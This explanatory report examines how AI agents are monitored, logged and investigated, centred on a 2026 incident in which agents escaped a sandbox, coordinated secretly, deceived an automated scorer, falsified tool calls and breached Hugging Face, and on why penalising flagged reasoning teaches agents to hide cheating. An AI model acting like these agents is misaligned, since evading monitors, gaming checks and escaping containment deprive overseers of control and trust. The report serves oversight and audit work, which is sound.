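But the monitors detected the breach only after the sandbox had failed to prevent it. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 108 calls in 18 minutes. If 0.8% of them were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of calls on its public API, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be about 58%. Most calls in a sandbox are probably less consequential than those in the sample, so this figure illustrates the effect of the delay and is not an estimate of the danger in September.

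The 15-minute and three-minute figures also cover only detection and the start of the review. An overseer needs to know how long the agent kept acting after that, because reading an alert does not stop the agent. A complete response time would run from the first unauthorised act until the agent could no longer act, with separate entries for the alert, the first human review, the order to stop and the actual stop.

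A detected breach doesn't show how often the monitors miss breaches. If they had missed nine similar breaches that month, OpenAI might know only about the one they caught.

### The replay of July's incident

OpenAI also tested the expanded system on a recording of the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident. The company believes the warning would have given staff time to intervene, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports.

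The replay shows that the records contained signs of trouble early enough to be useful and that the new monitors can recognise them. It does not show that the new monitors are better than the ones OpenAI already used elsewhere, because the original evaluation had no misalignment monitor running to compare them with.

A system with a poor detection rate could also pass a single test. At 95% confidence, one success rules out only detection rates below 5%, because a system that catches 5% of such incidents has a 5% chance of passing. Even this limit assumes that the test case was a random example, but OpenAI strengthened its monitoring because of this incident, and the people who did so knew how it had unfolded. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen.

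The agents in a recording can't react to the monitors either. An agent that learned to write less about its plans, or to spread a suspicious action over several steps, might produce a different record. The replay also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that raised an alert every half-hour, whatever the agents did, would have passed.

Whether 30 hours would have been enough depends on when people receive the alert. July's agents were being evaluated, and according to Diario TI, staff can be paged at any hour only for frontier training. An alert raised at 8 p.m. on a Friday but held until 8 a.m. on Monday would reach them 60 hours later, long after the breach. An automatic pause, if it worked, could stop the agents during that delay.

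### The unknown miss rate

Diario TI notes that OpenAI's October post gives no detection rates. The post compares monitors built on different models, using recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on Terra or Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the monitor's instructions for Sol. A monitor's miss rate can therefore change when engineers replace the model or edit its instructions, so they would have to measure it again after either change.

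A monitor's misses are harder to measure in real traffic, because nobody knows how many dangerous cases it contains. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how often an earlier monitor for its coding agents missed misconduct in open-ended use. Engineers can count a monitor's flags and check whether they are correct, but to find the misses they also have to search the traffic it cleared.

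AI companies can create dangerous cases on purpose, much like inserting test events into what a human overseer sees. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes auditor agents that repeatedly alter a task and observe how a model responds, looking for conditions in which it misbehaves. The auditors have found models that used other people's credentials to complete tasks and models that invented replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI also uses such failures to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain them.

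The rule of three applies to such tests only if the cases are independent. A monitor that detects one trick may catch 3,000 variations of it and still miss a different one.

### Flags across training steps

OpenAI also uses monitors to follow how an agent changes during training. It tracks the number of misalignment flags, each of which concerns one attempt, from one training step to the next. A rising count can show that training itself is making the agent worse. OpenAI also looks for new kinds of misconduct and for old ones that return, and it uses all these results to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

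A falling count of flags is harder to interpret, like the falling intervention rates in the robot trials. Suppose that throughout training the agent cheats in 60 of every 100,000 attempts. At first it writes openly about 50 of these, and the monitor flags them. Later it writes openly about only 10, so the number of flags falls by 80% even though the agent cheats as often as before.

The count also changes when the tasks change. If engineers replace simple coding exercises with tasks that need network access, flags may rise because the agent has more opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI lists changing tasks, rare failures and missed misconduct among the limits of these measurements. It also notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, engineers can't see what the model would have done without it.

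The company compares models by having them continue the same recorded conversations while another language model simulates the tools' responses. This removes the differences between tasks, but small inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal to a model that the environment is artificial, and it may then behave differently.

A correct flag does not establish why an agent acted as it did. In one case that OpenAI disclosed from internal use, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as including monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. It may not have been trying to avoid oversight. Engineers should record the instruction along with the action, because misunderstandings and deliberate evasion need different remedies.

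### Why OpenAI keeps monitor signals out of the reward

Developers can lower an agent's reward when its behavior is flagged, so that it learns not to repeat that behavior. This can also teach the agent to avoid being caught, because training reinforces anything that avoids the penalty.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 when its program passes a check. It can solve the problem honestly, which works 40% of the time, or cheat, which always works. A monitor reads the agent's reasoning and catches 90% of cheating attempts when the agent writes down its plan to cheat, but only 20% when it doesn't.

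| What the agent does | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward, penalty of 1 when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cheats without writing it down | 1 | 0.8 |

Without the penalty, cheating earns the same reward whether or not the agent states its plan, so the agent has no incentive to hide it. The penalty makes silent cheating earn the most. The warehouse robot that broke its receiver had the same kind of incentive. Like the Road Runner agent that got past its blocker, this agent doesn't need to understand the monitor.

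A larger penalty can deter cheating, but only while the monitor catches enough of it. In this example, a penalty above 3 makes honesty the best choice. If the agent finds a way of cheating that the monitor catches only 1% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 60. If the monitor also flags 1% of honest attempts, no penalty is large enough, because any penalty reduces the average rewards for cheating and honesty equally.

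According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while hiding it in their reasoning. The company now keeps samples that trigger a misalignment monitor in the training data and leaves their rewards unchanged. Deleting them would also favour concealment. In the example, with ten open and ten silent cheats, deletion would leave an average of one open and eight silent ones, all with full reward.

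Monitoring happens alongside training, so training does not have to wait for each investigation. The agent may therefore have learned from a sample before anyone has examined it.

The practice has the same drawback as safe interruptibility, because an agent that learns nothing from the monitor has no reason to stop cheating. The cheating in the example still earns 1, so training continues to reinforce it. Engineers have to remove the cause some other way, such as by fixing the check so that cheating fails. In its August post, OpenAI says it is improving its reward models so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. This also penalises misconduct, but the penalty comes from the reward model rather than the monitor. If both rely on the same signs, the agent may still learn to evade both.

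A company can also end up selecting for models that evade its monitor, even if the monitor isn't part of the reward. If it trains eight versions of a model and keeps the one with the fewest flags, it may choose the best-behaved version or the one that best hides its conduct. A single choice like this has far less effect than millions of reward updates, but the effect grows if engineers repeatedly adjust training until the flags disappear. A company that uses flags to decide whether a run continues can't avoid this entirely, but it can keep a second monitor out of those decisions and use it only as a check.

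Keeping monitor signals out of the reward takes careful practice as well as a rule. OpenAI has reported that it accidentally graded models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research staff saw a draft of that report, and *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* raises the concern that companies may lack practices that reliably stop such mistakes before they affect several frontier models. An audit trail that records every input to the reward would let outsiders check whether monitor signals had entered it.

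Even without pressure from training, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what determines its actions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's motivations or goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. According to Diario TI, OpenAI also reports that advanced models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Monitors that depend on that reasoning may therefore become less reliable as models improve, even if the monitoring software stays the same.

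### Pausing a training run

A training run is easier to stop than a car or a walking robot, because engineers can resume it later from a saved copy of the model. OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the 7 August pause.

| When | What OpenAI paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face incident | Frontier models in research clusters, where runs could execute code or use tools with internet access | Resumed one workload at a time over the following weeks |
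| 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Many workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | On hold, with no end date given then |
| 20 September | Frontier reinforcement learning, after an agent reached an outside service | 11 days, until 1 October |

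The pauses show that a company can interrupt expensive training when its safeguards fail, but not how often it should have done so. OpenAI decided when to stop and when the repairs were good enough to resume, and it had commercial reasons not to wait too long. An outside reader would need to see the conditions for resuming that were set before the pause began to judge whether the company met or relaxed them.

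OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen containment. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. It says the company relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training because it cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment to prevent harm. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so engineers can find weaknesses first. Like the force limits on the robot arms, a sandbox works whether or not anyone is watching, but a software boundary can have flaws that nobody knows about.

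### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic has pledged to give independent evaluators inside the company the same level of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It gives these assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise.

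A team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months to assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such an attempt. In the first stage, the team will have access to saved copies of models from different points in training, records of interventions in training, and the behaviour that monitors flagged. The team can use these to look for misconduct that continued while the number of flags fell, a possibility that a chart of flags alone cannot rule out.

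Apollo will publish its methods, its conclusions and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If a finding rests on conversations with employees, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

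## Audit trails: what a log must hold, how it is protected and what the law requires

Assessors such as Apollo can check only what someone recorded. For a program that never changes, a version number and a list of inputs are often enough, because anyone can rerun it and see what it did. A learning agent changes as it practises and picks some of its actions at random, so its log has to hold more.

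### What each entry should hold

| Item | What it tells an investigator |
|---|---|
| Observation | What the agent had to go on when it chose |
| Proposed action and its probability | What the agent would have done, and whether it preferred that action or drew it by chance |
| Executed action | What the machine did |
| Intervention and overseer | Who stepped in, when and how |
| Reward | What the environment returned, and what training used instead if the two differ |
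| Policy version | Which of the run's many policies was acting |
| Exploration settings | How often the agent was choosing at random |
| Random seed | How to repeat the random choices |
| Time | The order of events and the delay before anyone responded |

The sample below shows three steps by a robot arm that has four possible actions and explores at random 10% of the time. To save space, it leaves out the observation, the seed and the exploration setting.

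| Entry | Time | Policy | Proposed action (probability) | Executed action | Intervention | Reward used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:05 | 4,812 | Lower the gripper (0.925) | Lower the gripper | None | 0 |
| 2 | 14:03:06 | 4,812 | Swing towards a person's hand (0.025) | Hold still | Blocked by overseer B | −1 |
| 3 | 14:03:07 | 4,813 | Lower the gripper (0.925) | Lower the gripper | None | 1 |

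If entry 2 omitted the proposed action and the intervention, it would show only an arm holding still near a person's hand, which looks like caution. A log of proposals alone would also mislead, because it would show a swing that never happened.

The probability in entry 2 helps to explain the swing. It is 0.025, the probability that random exploration gives each of the four actions, so the agent had not come to prefer the swing. If it were 0.925, the swing would be the action the agent rated best, and reducing exploration would make it more common.

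Recorded probabilities also let engineers estimate how a different policy would have performed without running it. They weight each logged result by

π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

which is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. Suppose a robot took a careful route on 100 of 1,000 trips and a fast route on the other 900, as its probabilities of 10% and 90% would suggest. Careful trips earned 0.8 and fast ones 0.5. For a new policy that would choose each route half the time, every careful trip counts five times and every fast trip counts five-ninths. The estimate is (100 × 5 × 0.8 + 900 × 5/9 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.65. But if an overseer always blocked an action, the log contains no results for it, and no weighting can supply them.

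An agent's training data can't replace an audit trail. HIL-SERL's buffers, for example, leave out the actions the operator overrode. Training buffers also commonly discard old steps to make room for new ones.

The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each run a unique identifier so that a company can reconstruct how it produced a model. This is enough to identify a finished model, but an agent that is still learning can go through thousands of policies in a single run, so each log entry also needs the policy version.

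### What engineers can replay

Engineers can often repeat the agent's own computation by loading the saved policy and giving it the recorded observation. With the same software and random seed, it should propose the same action. The seed is a number that determines the sequence of "random" numbers a program draws to make its choices. One extra draw shifts every later choice, so the log should also record how many numbers the program had already drawn.

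Even this can fail, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run. The difference changes a decision only if two actions are almost tied, but one changed action alters the experience that follows, and the rerun can end with a different policy. Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows the computation, or save copies of the policy during training and replay the short stretches between them.

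Events in the physical world can't be repeated exactly. Nobody can put a person's hand back exactly where it was or break the same glass twice. Interactions with outside services can't always be repeated exactly either. A web page may have changed by the next day, and repeating a request may send a second email.

Engineers can work around this by playing back the recorded responses instead of contacting the service again. This works until the agent takes an action it didn't take the first time, because the recording has no response to it. A replay of entry 2 can therefore confirm that the arm proposed the swing, but it can't show whether the swing would have hit the hand. Monitors are easier to test this way because they only read, so they don't need any new responses.

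### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is poor evidence if someone can alter it without leaving a trace. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the record changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and on the fingerprint before it:

H₁ = hash(entry 1), H₂ = hash(H₁, entry 2), H₃ = hash(H₂, entry 3)

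In a toy version, each of the three entries has a code number. To get each fingerprint, we multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry's code number and keep the last three digits. For the first entry, we use 0 as the previous fingerprint. If someone rewrites entry 2 to hide the block, its code number changes from 935 to 415.

| Entry | Original code number | Original fingerprint | Code number after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
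|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 935 | 819 | 415 | 299 |
| 3 | 250 | 983 | 250 | 343 |

Anyone who kept the last fingerprint, 983, can see that the log no longer matches it, even though entry 3 is unchanged. This toy rule is easy to cheat, because changing entry 3's code number to 890 would bring the last fingerprint back to 983. Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find such a replacement value.

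The chain gives little protection if the same company holds the log and every fingerprint. The company could rewrite entry 2, recompute the rest and present a chain with no visible fault. It could also delete entry 3 and claim that the log ended at 819. The usual remedy is to send the latest fingerprint at regular intervals to someone outside the company, such as an assessor or a regulator. A SHA-256 fingerprint is only 32 bytes long, and the recipient can't read the log from it. If the company sends one every hour, it can still rewrite up to an hour of the most recent entries without detection.

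A hash chain also can't restore what someone deleted. For that, someone else has to hold a copy of the log itself.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the recorder wrote them, and it is complete if the recorder wrote down every event it was meant to record. A hash chain helps only with integrity. If the recorder had been off during the blocked swing, entries 1 and 3 would still form a valid chain.

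Numbering log entries reveals later deletions, but not events that were never logged. A recorder can also write a short "still running" entry every second, so a pause shows when it was off. Neither method detects actions the agent takes through a channel the recorder doesn't cover. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, agents have weakened the monitoring of work they were setting up. The recorder should therefore run where the agent can't change it.

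A second, separate record makes it possible to estimate how many events are missing. Suppose an agent's transcripts show 900 outside connections, the network equipment shows 800, and 720 appear in both. The transcripts contain 90% of the connections the equipment recorded. If the two records miss connections independently, the true total is about 900 / 0.9 = 1,000. Together they show 980, so about 20 appear in neither. The estimate will be too low if both records tend to miss the same connections, and it would not change at all if an agent found a route that bypassed both.

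Engineers can also trigger test actions and check that each one appears in the log, which measures the recorder's miss rate just as inserted test events measure an overseer's.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the idea but notes that researchers still had to settle what the box should record, how often and over what period, and how to protect privacy.

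Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) set out a draft standard. The box stores sensor readings, motor positions, users' commands (including orders to halt), the robot's decisions and, if available, the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues point out that a robot that consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule.

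The draft has separate fields for the position demanded of a motor and the position it reached, but these may not correspond to the proposed and executed actions. If an overseer blocks a swing before the command reaches the motor, the demanded position is that of the safe substitute. Comparing the two fields would reveal a jammed motor, but the box would not record the blocked proposal unless the decision field recorded it before the block. Both motor fields and the decision field are optional, and the draft's sample record for a wheeled robot gives only the positions reached. The draft has no standard field for a reward, a random seed or an action's probability, although manufacturers can add their own fields.

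By default, the box records data from motors and short-range sensors every two seconds. An arm that acts ten times a second would take 20 actions between records. Once its memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest record. At the default rate, a box with room for 400 records would hold about 13 minutes of data, so someone would have to copy it soon after an accident.

The draft protects each record with a non-cryptographic checksum. This can detect accidental damage, but anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum to match. Each checksum covers only one record, so if a record disappears, the others remain valid.

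Timestamps can also be unreliable. The draft includes a field for the robot's own time in case it differs from the box's. The draft's sample log gives a "Halt" command and the later "Run" command the same time, although the surrounding records put them about 12 seconds apart. This is presumably a typing error, but someone who sorted the log by time would conclude that the robot never stopped. Numbering the entries would preserve the right order.

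### Recorders in automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers itself and the driver must take over on request. The car must carry a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which logs events such as the system switching on or off, takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres. Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, says such recorders are meant to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. A separate event data recorder stores measurements from around the time of a crash.

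A log of control changes has to be precise and read alongside other evidence. In the Tempe crash, the car handed control to the operator 0.02 seconds before impact. A log that recorded only who was in control would show the operator as the driver at impact, although the car had been driving until then.

According to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a DSSAD should also keep data for a defined period, let authorised people retrieve them in a standard format, prevent tampering and protect personal information. European Union rules for event data recorders also call for protection against manipulation and a way to anonymise the data.

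The rules are still developing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that the UN's forum on vehicle rules endorsed guidance on these recorders in June 2025. It adds that the working group then moved the guidance into annexes of a new regulation on automated driving, and that Sweden's representative asked whether Regulation 157 would change to match.

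An event log suits a car whose software stays fixed between updates, because after a crash investigators can test another car with the same version. If a car learned as it drove, no other car would have the same policy, so investigators would need a copy of the policy from the time of the crash.

### Privacy, storage and retention

Images take up most of the space in a robot's log. If an arm acts ten times a second and each step records 100 kilobytes of images and 200 bytes of other data, an hour's log holds 3.6 gigabytes of images and about 7 megabytes of other data. A company might therefore keep the other data for every step but images only from around each intervention. That would discard the images of dangers the overseer missed. Keeping a random sample of the remaining images would preserve some evidence of frequent misses.

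Saving every policy is impractical for large models. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes, so 10,000 copies would take 20 petabytes. Saving every hundredth copy cuts this to 200 terabytes, but engineers then have to recompute the policies in between, which runs into the rounding problem described above.

Logs also contain information about people. A robot's camera records bystanders, and the intervention field shows how quickly each overseer reacts. An employer could use these reaction times to judge staff, and overseers who know this may step in more often than they think necessary. If names are replaced with codes and the key is stored separately, researchers can compare overseers without identifying them.

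A request to delete personal data can conflict with a hash chain, because removing an image from an entry changes the entry's fingerprint. Engineers can avoid this by storing the image separately and putting only its fingerprint in the entry. If they delete the image, the chain stays valid and still shows that an image existed. A name needs more care, since anyone could compute the fingerprints of likely names and compare them with the one in the entry. Adding a long random number to the name before hashing prevents this, provided that engineers delete the number along with the name.

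### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and the safety of critical infrastructure. An AI safety component can also be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device.

The duties on logs and oversight do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not reword the articles on logs and oversight.

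| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Provider | People can oversee the system, override it and bring it to a safe stop | The same dates |
| 15 | Provider | Systems that keep learning limit harmful feedback loops | The same dates |
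| 19 | Provider | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer, the organisation using the system | Trained overseers with authority to act, monitoring, and logs kept for at least six months | The same dates |
| 60 and 61 | Provider testing in the real world | Informed consent, qualified overseers and decisions that people can reverse | 2 August 2026 |

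Article 12 mostly states what logs are for. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the log must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a provider could argue that a log of executed actions alone is enough. A critic could reply that the article covers events relevant to identifying risks, which clearly include a blocked swing at someone's hand.

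*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible or from how people exercised oversight. Such a log might show that someone approved a command but not what information was on their screen.

Article 14 requires a stop button or something similar, and a design that helps overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. It sets no maximum miss rate or reaction time, so a provider could install a working button for an operator who, like the one in Tempe, is not watching.

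Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Six months may be too short for an agent that learns slowly. If a wrongly assigned penalty in January causes an accident in December, the log entry that explains the accident may already have been deleted.

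### Agents that keep learning after release

Article 15 requires systems that continue to learn in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this feedback loop as a cycle in which a model's outputs change the data it receives.

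A reinforcement-learning agent's actions determine what it sees next. By staying to the left of the barrier, the Space Invaders agent kept its overseer from seeing how it treated the other barriers. Article 15 might cover this, but its wording is about bias and doesn't mention agents that learn to avoid their overseers.

A provider also has to know when learning has changed the system enough to count as a substantial modification. Under the Act, this is a change that was not planned in the original safety assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Article 43 exempts changes that the provider defined in advance for a system that keeps learning. To show that an agent stayed within those limits, the provider would need a record of the agent's policy versions and of tests of how they behaved. Recital 155 describes monitoring after release as key to handling the risks from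 systems that continue to learn.

Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether an agent's design counts as changed when it has learned a very different policy but its code is the same.

Many robots will be regulated differently because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I whose products are largely exempt from direct application of the AI Act. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and Article 19, among others, so they should include duties on logs. They need not reflect Article 26, so a factory that uses a learning robot arm may have no duty under these rules to appoint trained overseers or keep the logs, though workplace-safety law may still require some of this.

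An agent that runs a cooling plant may also fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the Omnibus, systems that are used only to optimise performance and do not affect safety are not safety components. A system does count as one if its failure would endanger health and safety, so whether the agent counts depends on what would happen if the cooling failed.

### Agents still in training

Article 2 exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most training in this field takes place during that period. A company that trains a robot arm in its own laboratory has no duty to log blocked actions under Article 12 or to provide an overseer under Article 14.

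The development exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 60, the people overseeing such a test must have suitable qualifications, training and authority, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*. Taken literally, the reversibility requirement rules out exploration that could cause irreversible damage, such as a collision.

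That condition may not apply to the robots for which it matters most. The Omnibus created Article 60a for machinery, cars and other products in the same part of Annex I. It lets each EU country decide whether to permit real-world tests and lists the parts of Article 60 that the country's rules must include. The list covers the requirement for qualified overseers but not the one for reversible decisions. Countries must still ensure a high level of health and safety protection, and they could require reversibility themselves.

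*Article 61*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires people to give informed consent before they take part in a real-world test. They can withdraw at any time and ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. Withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out, but the article doesn't address what an agent has learned from those data. If a robot learned to keep its distance from a participant who later withdrew, deleting the video would not remove that behaviour from its policy.

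Training runs for language models are harder to classify under the Act. A run in an isolated environment looks like development before release, so the high-risk duties would not apply. Article 60 concerns tests that a provider plans and carries out in the real world. It doesn't clearly cover a run that the developer meant to isolate but that reached an outside service, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it does not require a step-by-step log of training.

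### State law in the United States

In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. The state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe in it how they use outside assessors.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days of discovering them. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A developer can report such an incident only if its records reveal the deception, but the law neither specifies what a training log must contain nor requires an independent audit of it.

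## Investigations: what has been reconstructed from logs

After an incident, investigators have to work out from the logs what the agents did and, if possible, why. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more text than anyone could read. OpenAI let outside investigators study it, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and how much they trusted those findings.

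OpenAI was evaluating these agents. An evaluation measures a model without updating its policy, so the incident is not an example of exploration during training. But training runs for language-model agents produce the same kind of transcript, and anyone investigating such a run would face the same problems.

### What METR could examine

Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for the data they wanted. They received the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning.

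METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read came from 7 July or later. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. METR therefore did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, which is what an engineer overseeing a training run would most want to know.

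About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could conclude. OpenAI first gave them about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these they could learn how intruders behaved, but not what share of agents became intruders. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, whether or not they had attacked anything. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and that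 rate applies only to those that had found the board.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board | Messages and transcripts | Some agents also communicated elsewhere |
| They wanted to understand the scorer more than to steal answers | Written reasoning and messages | AI agents selected and summarised most of the examples |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | An automated search | The search missed cases that the investigators knew about |
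| Agents probably did not alter the board's records | Failed attempts in the transcripts | Agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied the board |
| Many agents' runs ended together early on 12 July | Times in the transcripts | The cause is unknown |

To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of messages could still have been missing by the rule of three, and the test did not cover messages sent elsewhere. Most transcripts also had small gaps. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

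Some agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. These falsified tool calls are a harder problem because a hash chain would not detect them, since the entry was already false when the recorder stored it. Every case that METR found was a small, obvious test. METR saw no intermediate cases, and argues that there would probably have been some if agents had gone on to hide large amounts of activity. This inference is reasonable, but it does not rule out falsification that left no trace.

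OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, apart from redactions it points out, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some editing decisions.

### When AI agents do the reading

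Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If the average were 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript. Reading all 1,300 would take about 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR describes as often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for three people to check thoroughly.

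The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one transcript, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, and the AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. A second copy of the same model is a weak check on a bias that both copies share.

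About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which created a further conflict of interest. METR found no instance of its AI readers lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because people can check them by other means. Descriptions of the agents' motives and of how well they cooperated depend much more on what the AI readers chose to report.

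### Warnings that people had already seen

OpenAI's own technical report describes signals that its staff noticed but did not act on. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff who investigated linked it to an evaluation whose agents were using a shared server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

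The agents' heavy use overloaded the server in early July. Staff rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. The attack began on 11 July, two weeks after the June alert, which gave people far more warning than the 30 hours that OpenAI's new monitors gave in a replay.

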